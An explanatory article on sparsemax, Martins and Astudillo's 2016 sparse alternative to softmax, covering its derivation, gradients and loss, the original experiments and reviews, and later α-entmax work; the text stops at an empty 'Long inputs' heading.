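# Sparsemax: Martins and Astudillo's sparse alternative to softmax

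## How does sparsemax work, and how does it differ from softmax?

Sparsemax turns a list of numbers into a list of probabilities, some of which can be exactly zero. Softmax, the standard function for this in machine learning, gives every option at least a little probability. Martins and Astudillo proposed sparsemax as an alternative in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (ICML 2016). They intended it for attention, the part of a neural network that weights some pieces of the input more than others, and for multi-label classification, where an example can have several correct labels.

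### Scores, softmax and attention

A classifier that must choose among K options first computes a score for each one, which can be any real number. A further step converts the scores z = (z_1, …, z_K) into probabilities, which are K non-negative numbers that sum to one. The set of all such lists of K numbers is the probability simplex. With two options it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and with three it is a triangle. Each corner of the simplex puts all the probability on one option, and every point on the boundary has at least one zero.

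Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

softmax_i(z) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The rest of this section uses an example of four options with scores z = (1.2, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5). Softmax exponentiates the scores, giving about 3.32, 2.46, 1.35 and 0.61, then divides by their sum to get probabilities of about (0.43, 0.32, 0.17, 0.08). Because the exponential of any real number is positive, softmax never gives an option a probability of zero. Even if the fourth score were −20, that option would have a probability of about three in ten billion.

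Networks use softmax at the output, to choose a label or a word, and internally, in attention. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019) describes attention in a translation system. The network encodes each source word as a vector h_j. Before producing the next word of the translation, it computes a score for every source word from h_j and the network's current state, converts the scores into weights p_j, and takes the weighted average Σ_j p_j h_j. This average summarizes the source sentence, and the next word depends on it. If the four example scores belonged to four source words, softmax would mix all four vectors and put about a quarter of the weight on the last two.

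Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also average vectors in this way. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* that over long texts, many small weights on irrelevant positions can dilute the few that matter.

### Projection onto the simplex

Sparsemax returns the point of the simplex that lies closest to the scores in ordinary Euclidean distance:

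sparsemax(z) = the p in the simplex that minimises ‖p − z‖²

For the example this is (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the scores is 0.945, against about 1.28 for the softmax output.

The zeros arise because probabilities can't be negative. If they only had to sum to one, the list closest to the scores would come from subtracting the same amount from every score. The example scores sum to 1.9, so each would lose 0.225, giving (0.975, 0.675, 0.075, −0.725). Setting the negative last number to zero and subtracting the excess equally from the other three gives roughly 0.73, 0.43 and −0.17. The third is now negative, so it becomes zero too. The other two original scores then each lose 0.55, which leaves 0.65 and 0.35.

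The general solution has the same shape:

p_i = max(0, z_i − τ)

The number τ is the threshold. Options with scores above it keep the excess as their probability, and options at or below it get zero. The options with positive probability form the support, written S, and |S| is their number. Martins and Astudillo obtain the formula from the standard optimality conditions for constrained minimisation. These introduce one multiplier, τ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and a multiplier μ_i ≥ 0 for each requirement p_i ≥ 0. At the solution p_i = z_i − τ + μ_i, and μ_i can be positive only where p_i is zero. So a positive p_i must equal z_i − τ, and a zero p_i requires z_i ≤ τ. Since the probabilities in the support sum to one,

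τ = (Σ_{j∈S} z_j − 1) / |S|

The remaining step is to find the support. Sparsemax never gives a lower score more probability than a higher one, so the support must consist of the k highest scores for some k. The algorithm sorts the scores from highest to lowest, computes for each k the threshold that would apply if the top k formed the support, and checks whether the k-th score exceeds that threshold. It then uses the largest k that passes this check.

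| k | k-th highest score | Threshold if the top k form the support | Does the score exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.467 | no |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.225 | no |

Here k = 2 and τ = 0.55. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013) prove in *Projection onto the probability simplex* that once the test fails, it fails for every larger k, so a program can stop at the first failure. Sorting takes time proportional to K log K, but more elaborate methods avoid the full sort and take time proportional to K, as softmax does. Martins and Astudillo concede that sorting and selection seem to suit graphics processors less well than softmax's arithmetic.

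A cruder way to get zeros is to fix a number k in advance and apply softmax only to the k highest scores. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) notes that the selected set then changes abruptly, which makes the gradients discontinuous and may destabilise training. If the third score in the example rises from 0.3, its probability under top-two softmax stays at zero until the score passes 0.9, then jumps to about 0.43. Under sparsemax, the probability grows steadily from zero once the score passes 0.55. Sparsemax also determines the number of nonzero probabilities from the scores, so nobody has to choose k.

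### Scale, and what the two functions share

The number of zeros depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Multiplying all four scores by the same factor changes the result as follows.

| Factor | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.34, 0.29, 0.22, 0.15) | (0.53, 0.38, 0.08, 0) |
| 1 | (0.43, 0.32, 0.17, 0.08) | (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.57, 0.31, 0.09, 0.02) | (0.80, 0.20, 0, 0) |
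| 10/3 | (0.70, 0.26, 0.04, 0.002) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

Sparsemax therefore allows zeros but doesn't guarantee them. In the example, the third option gets a non-zero probability once the factor drops below 2/3, and the fourth once it drops below about 0.26, which leaves no zeros in the output. Dong and Arık (2023) use this dependence in *SLM*, a method for selecting input features, by deriving the factor that yields a chosen number of non-zero entries.

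As the last row of the table illustrates, dividing the scores by a "temperature" and lowering it towards zero pushes both functions towards a distribution concentrated on the highest score (or split equally among several that tie). Sparsemax reaches this limit once the temperature falls to the gap between the top two scores, here 0.3, while softmax only approaches it.

Martins and Astudillo prove several other properties that sparsemax and softmax share. When all scores are equal, both give the uniform distribution. Reordering the scores reorders the probabilities in the same way. Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged; in sparsemax, the threshold shifts by the same constant. A higher score never gets a lower probability, though under sparsemax two unequal scores can both get zero, as 0.3 and −0.5 do. The gap between two probabilities is at most the gap between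 their scores for sparsemax, and at most half of it for softmax. For two scores in the support of sparsemax, the gaps are equal, as in 0.65 − 0.35 = 1.2 − 0.9.

For two options with scores z = (t, 0), softmax gives the first option probability 1/(1 + exp(−t)). This is the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that never reaches 0 or 1. Sparsemax replaces it with a "hard" sigmoid, a straight ramp with flat ends. The first option's probability is then (t + 1)/2 when t is between −1 and 1, exactly 0 when t is lower, and exactly 1 when t is higher.

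Softmax and sparsemax both return the probabilities that maximise the average score plus a bonus for spreading the probability out. They differ only in the bonus, and later researchers built the α-entmax family on this fact.

### Gradients

Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error and computes how much each internal quantity contributed to it. A function inside a network therefore needs usable derivatives. The table of all derivatives ∂p_i/∂z_j is its Jacobian matrix. For softmax it is Diag(p) − pp^T, where Diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. For sparsemax it is

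J = Diag(s) − ss^T / |S|

where s has a 1 for every option in the support and a 0 elsewhere. The formula follows directly from p_i = z_i − τ. Raising a supported score by a small amount raises its own probability by that amount, but it also raises τ by 1/|S| of it, and every supported option loses that much. In the example, raising the first score by 0.01 moves the first two probabilities to 0.655 and 0.345.

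Sparsemax is differentiable except where an option is just entering or leaving the support. *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity* (2020) notes that small changes in the scores almost always leave the support unchanged, so these points cause little trouble in practice.

Peters and colleagues note that the sparsemax Jacobian depends on which options are in the support but not on their probabilities, so it is the same for (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). They suggest that other members of the α-entmax family may therefore give more informative gradients.

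Backpropagation uses only the product of the Jacobian with v, the vector of gradients arriving from the later layers. For sparsemax, this product is found by subtracting the average of v over the support from each supported entry and setting every other entry to zero. If v = (0.2, −0.4, 0.9, 0.1) and the support is the first two entries, the average is −0.1 and the scores receive the gradients (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0). The forward pass has already identified the support, so computing the non-zero entries takes time proportional to |S| instead of K. This can be much faster when there are thousands of options and only a handful are in the support, although the forward pass still has to examine every score.

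The same calculation shows a weakness of sparsemax. The third entry of v, 0.9, was the largest, but it had no effect. Softmax would have passed a gradient of about 0.14 to the third score. When sparsemax attention gives a word zero weight, the model gets no training signal through the attention weights for that sentence about whether the word should have received more.

How much this matters depends on where the scores come from. Dong and Arık use sparsemax on a single list of trainable scores, one per input feature, shared by all examples. They report that the support tends to collapse. In a test with 1,000 samples of 100 features each and a one-layer network meant to keep 30 features, the support fell well below 10 within 15 passes through the data. When they rescaled the scores during training, it stayed at 30. Under plain gradient steps, the support can shrink but not grow, because the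 gradients that reach the supported scores sum to zero and leave the total of those scores unchanged. The threshold therefore stays the same, or rises if a score drops out of the support. Excluded scores receive no gradient, so they don't move and remain excluded.

This is less of a problem in attention, where the network computes each input's scores using the same weights. An update from one sentence can therefore raise a word's score back above the threshold in another.

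### The sparsemax loss

Training a classifier also requires a loss, a number to be minimized. Softmax is usually paired with the negative log-likelihood, −log p_k, where k is the correct label. Summed over the training examples, this loss equals the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to all the correct labels together.

The log loss breaks down when p_k can be zero. If the third label is correct in the example, sparsemax gives it probability zero and the loss is infinite. One such case makes the total loss over the training set infinite. Martins and Astudillo consider adding a small constant ε to each probability before taking the logarithm, but reject this because the resulting loss is not convex. Its gradient also vanishes when the correct label is outside the support, because small changes in the scores leave p_k at zero.

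They start instead from the gradient. With softmax, the gradient of the log-likelihood loss with respect to the scores is softmax(z) − δ_k, where δ_k has a 1 at the correct label and zeros elsewhere. It is the prediction minus the target. The natural counterpart is a loss whose gradient is

sparsemax(z) − δ_k

and the task is to find a function with that gradient. The term −z_k supplies −δ_k. What remains is a function whose derivative with respect to each z_j is p_j, and ½ Σ_{j∈S} (z_j² − τ²) is one. For a supported option, the derivative of ½z_j² is z_j. The sum also holds |S| copies of −½τ², and τ grows by 1/|S| for each unit of z_j, so together they contribute −τ. The total is z_j − τ, which is p_j. For an option outside the support the derivative is zero, as it should be. Nothing jumps when an option enters the support, because at that moment z_j equals τ and its term is zero. Adding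 ½ makes the smallest possible loss zero:

L(z; k) = −z_k + ½ Σ_{j∈S} (z_j² − τ²) + ½

With the third label correct, the loss in the example is −0.3 + 0.8225 + 0.5 = 1.0225, and the gradient is (0.65, 0.35, −1, 0). A training step lowers the first two scores, raises the third and leaves the fourth alone. The zero gradient that affects attention does not stop learning here, because a correct label outside the support gets a gradient of −1, the largest possible in magnitude. Only wrong labels that already have probability zero get no gradient.

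Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, give an equivalent form that is easier to picture:

L = ½‖y − z‖² − ½‖p − z‖²

Here y is the target and p is the sparsemax output. The loss is half the squared distance from the scores to y, minus half the squared distance from the scores to p. In the example that is 1.495 − 0.4725, which again gives 1.0225. The loss is never negative, because p is by definition the point of the simplex closest to the scores.

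The sparsemax loss is convex in the scores. Its second derivatives form the sparsemax Jacobian, and its curvature in any direction v is the sum over the support of squared deviations of v from its average there, which cannot be negative. Training a linear classifier with this loss therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Deep networks have no such guarantee with either the sparsemax loss or softmax's logistic loss.

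The softmax loss is positive for any finite scores, so raising the correct score always reduces it, but the sparsemax loss is exactly zero once the correct score exceeds every other by at least 1. If the first label were correct in the example, its lead of 0.3 would give a sparsemax loss of 0.1225, and raising its score to 1.9 would bring the loss to zero. Support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, use a "hinge" loss with the same margin of 1, but that loss has a kink, while the sparsemax loss is differentiable everywhere.

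With only two classes, the loss depends on t, the correct class's score minus the other class's score. It is 0 for t ≥ 1, (t − 1)²/4 for t between −1 and 1, and −t for t ≤ −1. Statisticians already knew this function as the modified Huber loss, a classification variant of a loss from robust statistics. It grows only linearly for bad mistakes, so a few mislabelled examples have less influence than under a squared error.

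When several labels are correct, the target becomes a distribution q. The loss replaces z_k with the weighted sum Σ_j q_j z_j and the final ½ with ½‖q‖², and its gradient is sparsemax(z) − q. If the first and third labels are both correct, with equal shares, then q = (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), the loss is 0.3225 and the gradient is (0.15, 0.35, −0.5, 0). A sparsemax model can match this target exactly, but a softmax model can't, because q contains zeros. With equal shares, though, the sparsemax loss reaches zero only when the two correct labels have identical scores and all others trail by at least ½.

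### What was already known in 2016

Sparsemax uses a projection that was already known. Peters and colleagues trace the exact sorting method to a 1974 paper by Held, Wolfe and Crowder. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang credit Brucker (1984) and Pardalos and Kovoor (1990) with solving more general versions of the problem. Their pseudocode, taken from Duchi and colleagues (2008), is the sparsemax algorithm in different notation. Martins and Astudillo call projection onto the simplex a well-studied problem and the threshold formula a well-known result.

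Martins and Astudillo's contribution was to use the projection in place of softmax inside a neural network. This required comparing its properties with softmax's, deriving its Jacobian and finding an efficient rule for backpropagation. As far as they knew, their loss was also new, except in the two-class case. Blondel and colleagues, including Martins, later called its derivation "relatively ad-hoc" and derived the same loss from a general method that also produces the softmax loss.

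## What did the 2016 experiments show, and what did the reviewers make of them?

Martins and Astudillo were cautious about how well sparsemax predicts, calling their results "promising" and saying that sparsemax attention performed about as well as softmax attention. They argued from the mathematics that sparsemax takes less computation to differentiate and can make backpropagation faster. They also argued that the zeros in its output make a model easier to interpret, because they narrow down which inputs could be relevant to a decision. All three of their experiments measure prediction, and none measures speed. The only evidence on interpretability is four example sentences from the third experiment.

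### Synthetic documents

The first experiment used artificial documents, each a mixture of topics, and the task was to estimate the topic proportions from the words. For each document, Martins and Astudillo randomly chose a length and between 1 and K topics, where K was the total number of topics, then sampled words from the mixture of the chosen topics' word distributions. In one version a document's topics had equal shares, and in the other the shares were random. K was 10 or 50, the vocabulary also had K words, and the average document length ranged from 200 to 2,000 words. Each dataset had 1,200 training and 1,000 test documents.

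Martins and Astudillo trained linear models with the sparsemax loss and with the softmax loss, then compared the predicted proportions with the true ones. They used the mean squared error and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and stays finite when some probabilities are zero. The two losses did about equally well on short documents. Once the average length passed 400 words, sparsemax was consistently better, whether the true proportions were equal or random. Martins and Astudillo attribute this to the stronger signal in longer documents about which topics are present, which lets sparsemax find the right support and give every absent topic a probability of exactly zero, as softmax cannot.

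The experiment confirms that the loss works as designed when the true proportions contain zeros. This setting is the most favourable to sparsemax, and Martins and Astudillo write that they expected it to perform best there. The second experiment partly tests how often real data look like this.

### Multi-label classification

Martins and Astudillo next compared three linear methods on five standard datasets of images, music, other audio and text. The "logistic" method trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and predicts every label whose probability exceeds a tuned threshold. The softmax method trains one model to divide probability equally among the correct labels, and also uses a tuned threshold. The sparsemax method uses the sparsemax loss and predicts every label with a non-zero probability.

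Sparsemax needs no threshold in principle, but Martins and Astudillo found it helpful to multiply the scores by a constant t at test time, before applying sparsemax. As in the earlier example of scaled scores, a larger t produces more zeros, so the model predicts fewer labels and t acts as a tuned cut-off. They chose t from ten values between 0.5 and 5, using held-out data or cross-validation, and chose the other two methods' thresholds in the same way from ten values each.

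The measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the model predicts). Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Each cell in the last three columns gives micro-F1, then macro-F1.

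| Dataset | Labels | Training / test examples | Logistic | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (images) | 6 | 1,211 / 1,196 | 70.96 / 72.95 | 74.01 / 75.03 | 73.45 / 74.57 |
| Emotions (music) | 6 | 393 / 202 | 66.75 / 68.56 | 67.34 / 67.51 | 66.38 / 66.07 |
| Birds (audio) | 19 | 323 / 322 | 45.78 / 33.77 | 48.67 / 37.06 | 49.44 / 39.13 |
| CAL500 (music) | 174 | 400 / 100 | 48.88 / 24.49 | 47.46 / 23.51 | 48.47 / 26.20 |
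| Reuters (text) | 103 | 23,149 / 781,265 | 81.19 / 60.02 | 79.47 / 56.30 | 80.00 / 61.27 |

Sparsemax had the best score in four of the ten comparisons, and the other two methods in three each. Martins and Astudillo call this a slight advantage, but it is the most even split possible of ten wins among three methods.

Martins and Astudillo also suggest that sparsemax is better suited to problems with many labels. The table partly supports this. Sparsemax lost to softmax in all four comparisons on the two datasets with six labels, and beat it in all six on the datasets with 19 or more. The results against the logistic method are less clear. Sparsemax won both comparisons on Birds, but on CAL500 and Reuters it won only on macro-F1, which would fit an advantage on rare labels. Five datasets are few for such a claim, and these differ in much besides the number of labels. Three of them also have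 very small test sets. On Reuters, whose test set is large enough to make chance differences small, sparsemax was 1.25 points ahead of the logistic method on macro-F1 and 1.19 behind on micro-F1.

### Attention for natural language inference

The third experiment used sparsemax inside a neural network for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, from the Stanford NLP Group, gives the example of a premise about a soccer game with several male players, which entails that some men are playing a sport. SNLI contains about 570,000 such pairs, written and labelled by people.

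Martins and Astudillo took their design from Rocktäschel and colleagues (2015). A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running state, turns the premise into one vector h_i per word. A second recurrent network starts from the last premise state and reads the hypothesis, ending in a vector h_N. The attention mechanism then gives each premise word a score

z_i = v · tanh(A h_i + B h_N + b)

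where the network learns v, A, B and b. The network averages the premise vectors using softmax or sparsemax weights, combines this average with h_N and passes the result to an ordinary softmax layer, which chooses among the three answers. The experiment therefore tested sparsemax only in the attention step and did not use the sparsemax loss.

Martins and Astudillo compared four versions. The first had no attention and used the last premise state in place of the average. The second gave each word an independent weight between 0 and 1, so the weights didn't have to sum to one. The third used softmax, and the fourth used sparsemax.

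| Attention | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 80.99 |
| Independent weights | 82.11 | 80.84 |
| Softmax | 82.86 | 82.08 |
| Sparsemax | 82.52 | 82.20 |

Sparsemax was 0.12 points ahead of softmax on the test set, or about 12 sentence pairs. On the development set, softmax was ahead by about 34 pairs. These counts are based on 10,000 pairs in each set, the size listed on the Hugging Face dataset card and in course notes by Christopher Potts, a co-author of the corpus.

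A lead of 12 test pairs is well within the range of chance. A standard paired test would count it as significant only if there were fewer than about 38 pairs that one system got right and the other got wrong, and two separately trained networks with 82% accuracy would normally differ on hundreds. The paper also gives a single result for each system, so it doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. Martins and Astudillo conclude only that the two systems "perform similarly", which is consistent with these results. Using either softmax or sparsemax attention instead of none brought a much larger gain, of 109 to 121 test pairs.

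Neither system was especially accurate for its time. Rocktäschel and colleagues had reached 82.3% with their softmax version and 83.5% with one that attends to the premise again for each word of the hypothesis. Martins and Astudillo suggest that different word vectors and a simpler type of recurrent unit may explain the shortfall. The Stanford NLP Group lists another 2015 model at 86.1%, and the best result in its table, from 2021, is 93.1%. The experiment is best read as a comparison of two attention functions within one modest recurrent network.

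### The four example sentences

Martins and Astudillo print four premises with the words that received non-zero weight in bold, to show that sparse attention is easier to interpret. In the first, a boy rides a camel while on his phone, and the hypothesis is that a boy is riding an animal. In the other three, the hypothesis contradicts the premise. A girl in a pink coat becomes a girl in a blue jacket, two dogs frolicking on grass become two dogs swimming in a lake, and a laughing man and his neighbour become two mimes sitting in silence. The system classified all four correctly. Martins and Astudillo say that it selected only a few words in each premise, and that these words were key to the decision. They add that such a selection should help most with long sentences, such as the 26-word premise about the two men.

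Martins and Astudillo took the sentences from Rocktäschel and colleagues, so they did not search their own system's outputs for flattering cases. But there are only four examples, a very small number, and they include no errors and no pair labeled "neutral". Nobody tested whether the bold words helped a reader predict or understand the answer, or whether deleting them would have changed it.

A word with zero attention weight may still have affected the network's decision. The second recurrent network starts from the last premise state, so information about the whole premise can reach the answer without passing through the attention step. Martins used the same four sentences to illustrate the method's interpretability in a 2018 workshop presentation, *Beyond Softmax*. Other researchers later tested the interpretability claim more directly.

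### The reviews and the reply

ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published three anonymous reviews. All three reviewers praised the writing, and none found a mistake in the mathematics. They differed on how much the experiments showed.

The second reviewer was the most enthusiastic and judged the paper "ready for publication as is". This reviewer especially valued the loss as a version of the Huber loss for more than two classes, and thought the paper so useful that someone should have written it years earlier.

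The first reviewer found the mathematics elegant but doubted that the paper would have much impact. The reviewer thought sparsemax had to beat softmax on speed, accuracy or interpretability to have a major impact, and that the paper gave "glimpses" of all three without being convincing on any. It had not demonstrated or measured the faster backpropagation, and it had not clearly shown better accuracy except on synthetic data. The reviewer found the multi-label results unclear and noted that sparsemax led on the SNLI test set but not on the development set, and that Rocktäschel and colleagues had reported higher scores with softmax attention.

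On interpretability, the reviewer asked to see softmax attention on the same four sentences, for instance by marking every word whose weight exceeded some threshold. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether sparsemax picks out different words or merely removes the small weights from a similar ranking. The reviewer also called the constant t "tricky and sketchy" and asked how Martins and Astudillo had set it. Their February 2016 preprint describes the tuning but gives no results without t, so it's unclear how much the multi-label scores depend on t.

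The third reviewer thought that both the function and the loss were new and could have many uses but, like the first reviewer, asked how sparse the outputs were. This reviewer also asked whether users could control the sparsity, and how sparsemax compared with softmax in actual running time, both in training and in use. The paper describes only the slower algorithm, which sorts the scores, and just cites the linear-time ones.

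In their reply, which ICML also published, Martins and Astudillo reported that sparsemax gave non-zero weight to 24.6% of the premise words in the SNLI development set. At that rate it would keep about two words of the nine-word premise about the dogs and about six of the 26-word premise about the two men. The 24.6% figure is better evidence than the four examples that sparsemax focuses on a few words, because it covers the whole development set, but it doesn't show that sparsemax selected the right ones.

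Martins and Astudillo pointed to the constant t from the multi-label experiments as a way to control sparsity. This control is only indirect, because the number of zeros a given t produces depends on the scores. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues later objected in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* that sparsemax offers no explicit control.

Martins and Astudillo promised to add the 24.6% figure, which is missing from the preprint, to the final version. The abstract in the conference proceedings is identical to the preprint's. It still calls the results promising and the attention performance similar to that of softmax, so the reviews did not lead the authors to strengthen or weaken their main claims.

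Martins and Astudillo report no timings, and their experiments would have been a poor test of speed anyway. The saving in backpropagation matters most with thousands of options, but the largest label set had 174 labels, and the SNLI premises are short image captions. On the concern about graphics processors, they cite a 2012 study by Alabi and colleagues of fast selection algorithms for such hardware. They also suggest that sparsemax could save computation in hierarchical attention, where a zero weight high in the hierarchy removes everything below it, but leave that for future work. In *Sparse Communication* (2021), Martins described sparsemax's forward pass as "(almost) as fast as softmax".

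## How did later researchers change sparsemax, and where is it used?

Most later work on attention uses a less sparse variant of sparsemax. In 2019, Peters and colleagues introduced the α-entmax family, which includes both softmax (α = 1) and sparsemax (α = 2). According to *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), 1.5-entmax, halfway between them, has become the default in sparse attention research. Only a few of the results from 2025 and 2026 therefore concern sparsemax itself.

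### From two entropies to one family

Sparsemax minimises ‖p − z‖², which expands to ‖p‖² − 2p·z + ‖z‖². Here p·z is the average score, Σ p_i z_i. The last term doesn't depend on p, so sparsemax also maximises p·z − ½‖p‖². Since the probabilities sum to one, adding the constant ½ turns −½‖p‖² into ½ Σ p_i(1 − p_i), a measure of spread called the Gini entropy. Softmax maximises the same expression with the Shannon entropy:

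softmax(z) = the p in the simplex that maximises p·z − Σ p_i log p_i

sparsemax(z) = the p in the simplex that maximises p·z + ½ Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

Both entropies are zero when one option has all the probability and largest when every option has an equal share. They differ in how fast they grow as an option's probability rises from zero. The slope of −p log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so softmax gives every option some probability. The slope of ½p(1 − p) at zero is only ½, which a low enough score outweighs, so sparsemax can give an option zero probability.

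Peters and colleagues joined the two with a family of entropies that Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988:

H_α(p) = Σ (p_i − p_i^α) / (α(α − 1))

This approaches the Shannon entropy as α approaches 1 and equals the Gini entropy at α = 2. Maximising p·z + H_α(p) gives α-entmax, whose solution for α > 1 is

p_i = max(0, (α − 1)z_i − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

At α = 2 the exponent is 1 and the formula is that of sparsemax. Every α above 1 allows exact zeros, but a smaller α produces fewer of them. For the earlier scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5), the results are:

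| Function | Probabilities | Lead at which the top option takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | (0.43, 0.32, 0.17, 0.08) | never |
| 1.5-entmax | (0.557, 0.355, 0.088, 0) | 2 |
| Sparsemax | (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0) | 1 |

The exponent also explains why the sparsemax gradient does not depend on how probability is divided within the support. For a fixed threshold, a supported option's sparsemax probability rises one for one with its score, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. For other values of α, the relationship is curved, with slope p_i^(2−α), which is the square root of p_i at α = 1.5. In the Jacobian, these slopes replace the 1s in the sparsemax vector s, and the sum of s replaces |S|.

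If the first score rises slightly in the earlier examples, (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), the first probability under sparsemax rises by half as much in both cases. Under 1.5-entmax, it rises by about 0.09 times the change in score in the first case and 0.35 times in the second, so the probabilities change less when one option already has nearly all the weight than when two are evenly split. The slope of 1.5-entmax also shrinks to zero as an option leaves the support, whereas the slope of sparsemax changes abruptly there. Options outside the support still get no gradient.

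Blondel and colleagues also derive a loss from any suitable entropy H. They take the largest possible value of p·z + H(p) and subtract the value of the same expression at the target. The result, which they call a Fenchel-Young loss, is convex and is zero only when the prediction equals the target. Its gradient is the prediction minus the target. Shannon entropy gives the usual log loss, and Gini entropy gives the sparsemax loss. In the earlier example with the third label correct, the maximum is 1.3225 and the value at the target is 0.3, which again gives a loss of 1.0225. The same method gives a loss for every α.

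### Translation and word inflection in 2019

Peters and colleagues tested the family in recurrent networks, as Martins and Astudillo had, but now with the new functions in both the attention step and the output layer. They translated between English and each of German, Japanese and Romanian. The measure was BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. With the same α in both places, 1.5-entmax scored highest in all six directions, while sparsemax mostly trailed softmax. Four of the directions show the pattern, with each score an average of three runs:

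| Direction | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 21.86 | 22.42 | 20.82 |
| English to Japanese | 25.21 | 26.00 | 23.84 |
| English to Romanian | 28.12 | 28.84 | 28.03 |
| Romanian to English | 29.12 | 30.15 | 29.20 |

In German-to-English translation, softmax attended to 24.25 source words on average, 1.5-entmax to 5.55 and sparsemax to 3.75. In the output layer, softmax gave some probability to all 17,993 vocabulary entries, 1.5-entmax to about 16 and sparsemax to between 7 and 8.

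Peters and colleagues then varied α in either the attention or the output layer while holding it at 1.5 in the other. Sparser attention made very little difference to accuracy. Changing α in the output layer and its loss mattered much more. Accuracy was highest with α near 1.33 and fell when α was too large. Sparsemax's low translation scores therefore probably come more from its output layer than from its attention. A sentence often has many acceptable next words, and sparsemax may rule out too many of them.

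The other task, morphological inflection, leaves less room for choice of output. Given a word such as "draw" and a grammatical description, the network must produce the matching form, such as "drawn". With about 10,000 training examples for each of 86 languages, replacing softmax with sparsemax in the output layer alone raised accuracy from 93.15% to 94.59%, while replacing it in attention alone lowered accuracy to 90.98%. With about 1,000 examples for each of 102 languages, the best combination was sparsemax at the output and 1.5-entmax in attention, which reached 85.03%, compared with 82.55% for softmax in both places.

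Sparse outputs can also guarantee that these systems find the most probable answer. The systems usually keep only a few partial answers at a time, so they can miss the best one. If all the answers they drop have zero probability, the search is exact. Peters and colleagues' best model in the larger setting gave this guarantee for 87% of validation examples.

They partly answered the 2016 reviewers' question about speed by timing training on German-English. On one graphics processor (GPU), training ran at about 14,500 target words per second with softmax and 13,000 with 1.5-entmax, for which they found an exact sorting algorithm. A method that works for any α, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the threshold, reached 10,500. None of these figures is for sparsemax's own algorithm.

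### Learned sparsity and feature selection

Transformers run several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) let each head learn its own α, so that some could stay close to softmax while others became sparse. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) places this method in a line of work that also includes a version for continuous domains. SparseMAP (Niculae and colleagues, 2018) extends sparsemax from single options to whole structures.

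*When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (2026) shows how entmax's α parameter affects sparsity in a network that passes information between linked items. Over ten training runs on one benchmark graph, entmax set 12.0% of attention weights to zero at α = 1.2, 32.8% at α = 1.5 and 42.7% at α = 2, where it is the same as sparsemax.

Sparsemax itself is still used to choose input features. TabNet, a network that Arık and Pfister introduced in 2019 for data in tables, applies it at each processing step to select columns. *Batch-Invariant Spectral Intelligence for Robust and Explainable Insect Authentication* (2026) uses it to select wavelengths from a spectrum.

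*Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the sparsemax projection to turn the rewards of a group of generated samples into weights. *Coupled Dynamical System for Sparsemax Attention* (2026) rewrites the projection for Ising machines, which are computers made of coupled physical elements. Each weight a_i changes at the rate s_i − a_i − μ, where s_i is its score, and μ changes at the rate Σ a_i − 1. The weights stay between 0 and 1. When the system comes to rest, μ is the threshold and the weights are the sparsemax output.

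### Images

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and apply attention across them. Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, trained a small one with 1.5-entmax in every layer, then tested how well its patch representations support segmentation, the task of labelling each part of an image. The score, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, rose from 42.80 to 48.78 on Pascal VOC, from 19.85 to 21.97 on ADE20K and from 36.79 to 37.87 on Cityscapes. Image classification did not get worse. Su didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so the smaller gains in particular may be due to chance.

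Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, replaced softmax with α-entmax (α = 1.2) in the last attention layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, without retraining it. In the smaller of two CLIP models, with ordinary attention, this raised the VOC score from 13.35 to 23.25. They also tried a form of attention that compares the patches' "value" vectors with one another and already concentrates on the right object. With that attention, entmax lowered the smaller model's score from 45.27 to 42.52, so softmax still gave its best VOC result in this comparison. Entmax thus helped most where attention was poorly focused.

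Zohra and colleagues also tested whether the zeros themselves caused the improvement. At a lower image resolution, softmax scored 13.44 on VOC and entmax scored 21.75. Deleting the same number of weights at random gave 13.38, so it matters which weights become zero. Halving the softmax temperature, which sharpens attention without creating any zeros, gave 19.41, or about 70% of entmax's gain. Larger values of α reduced the benefit, which suggests that sparsemax may help less in this role.

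### Long inputs

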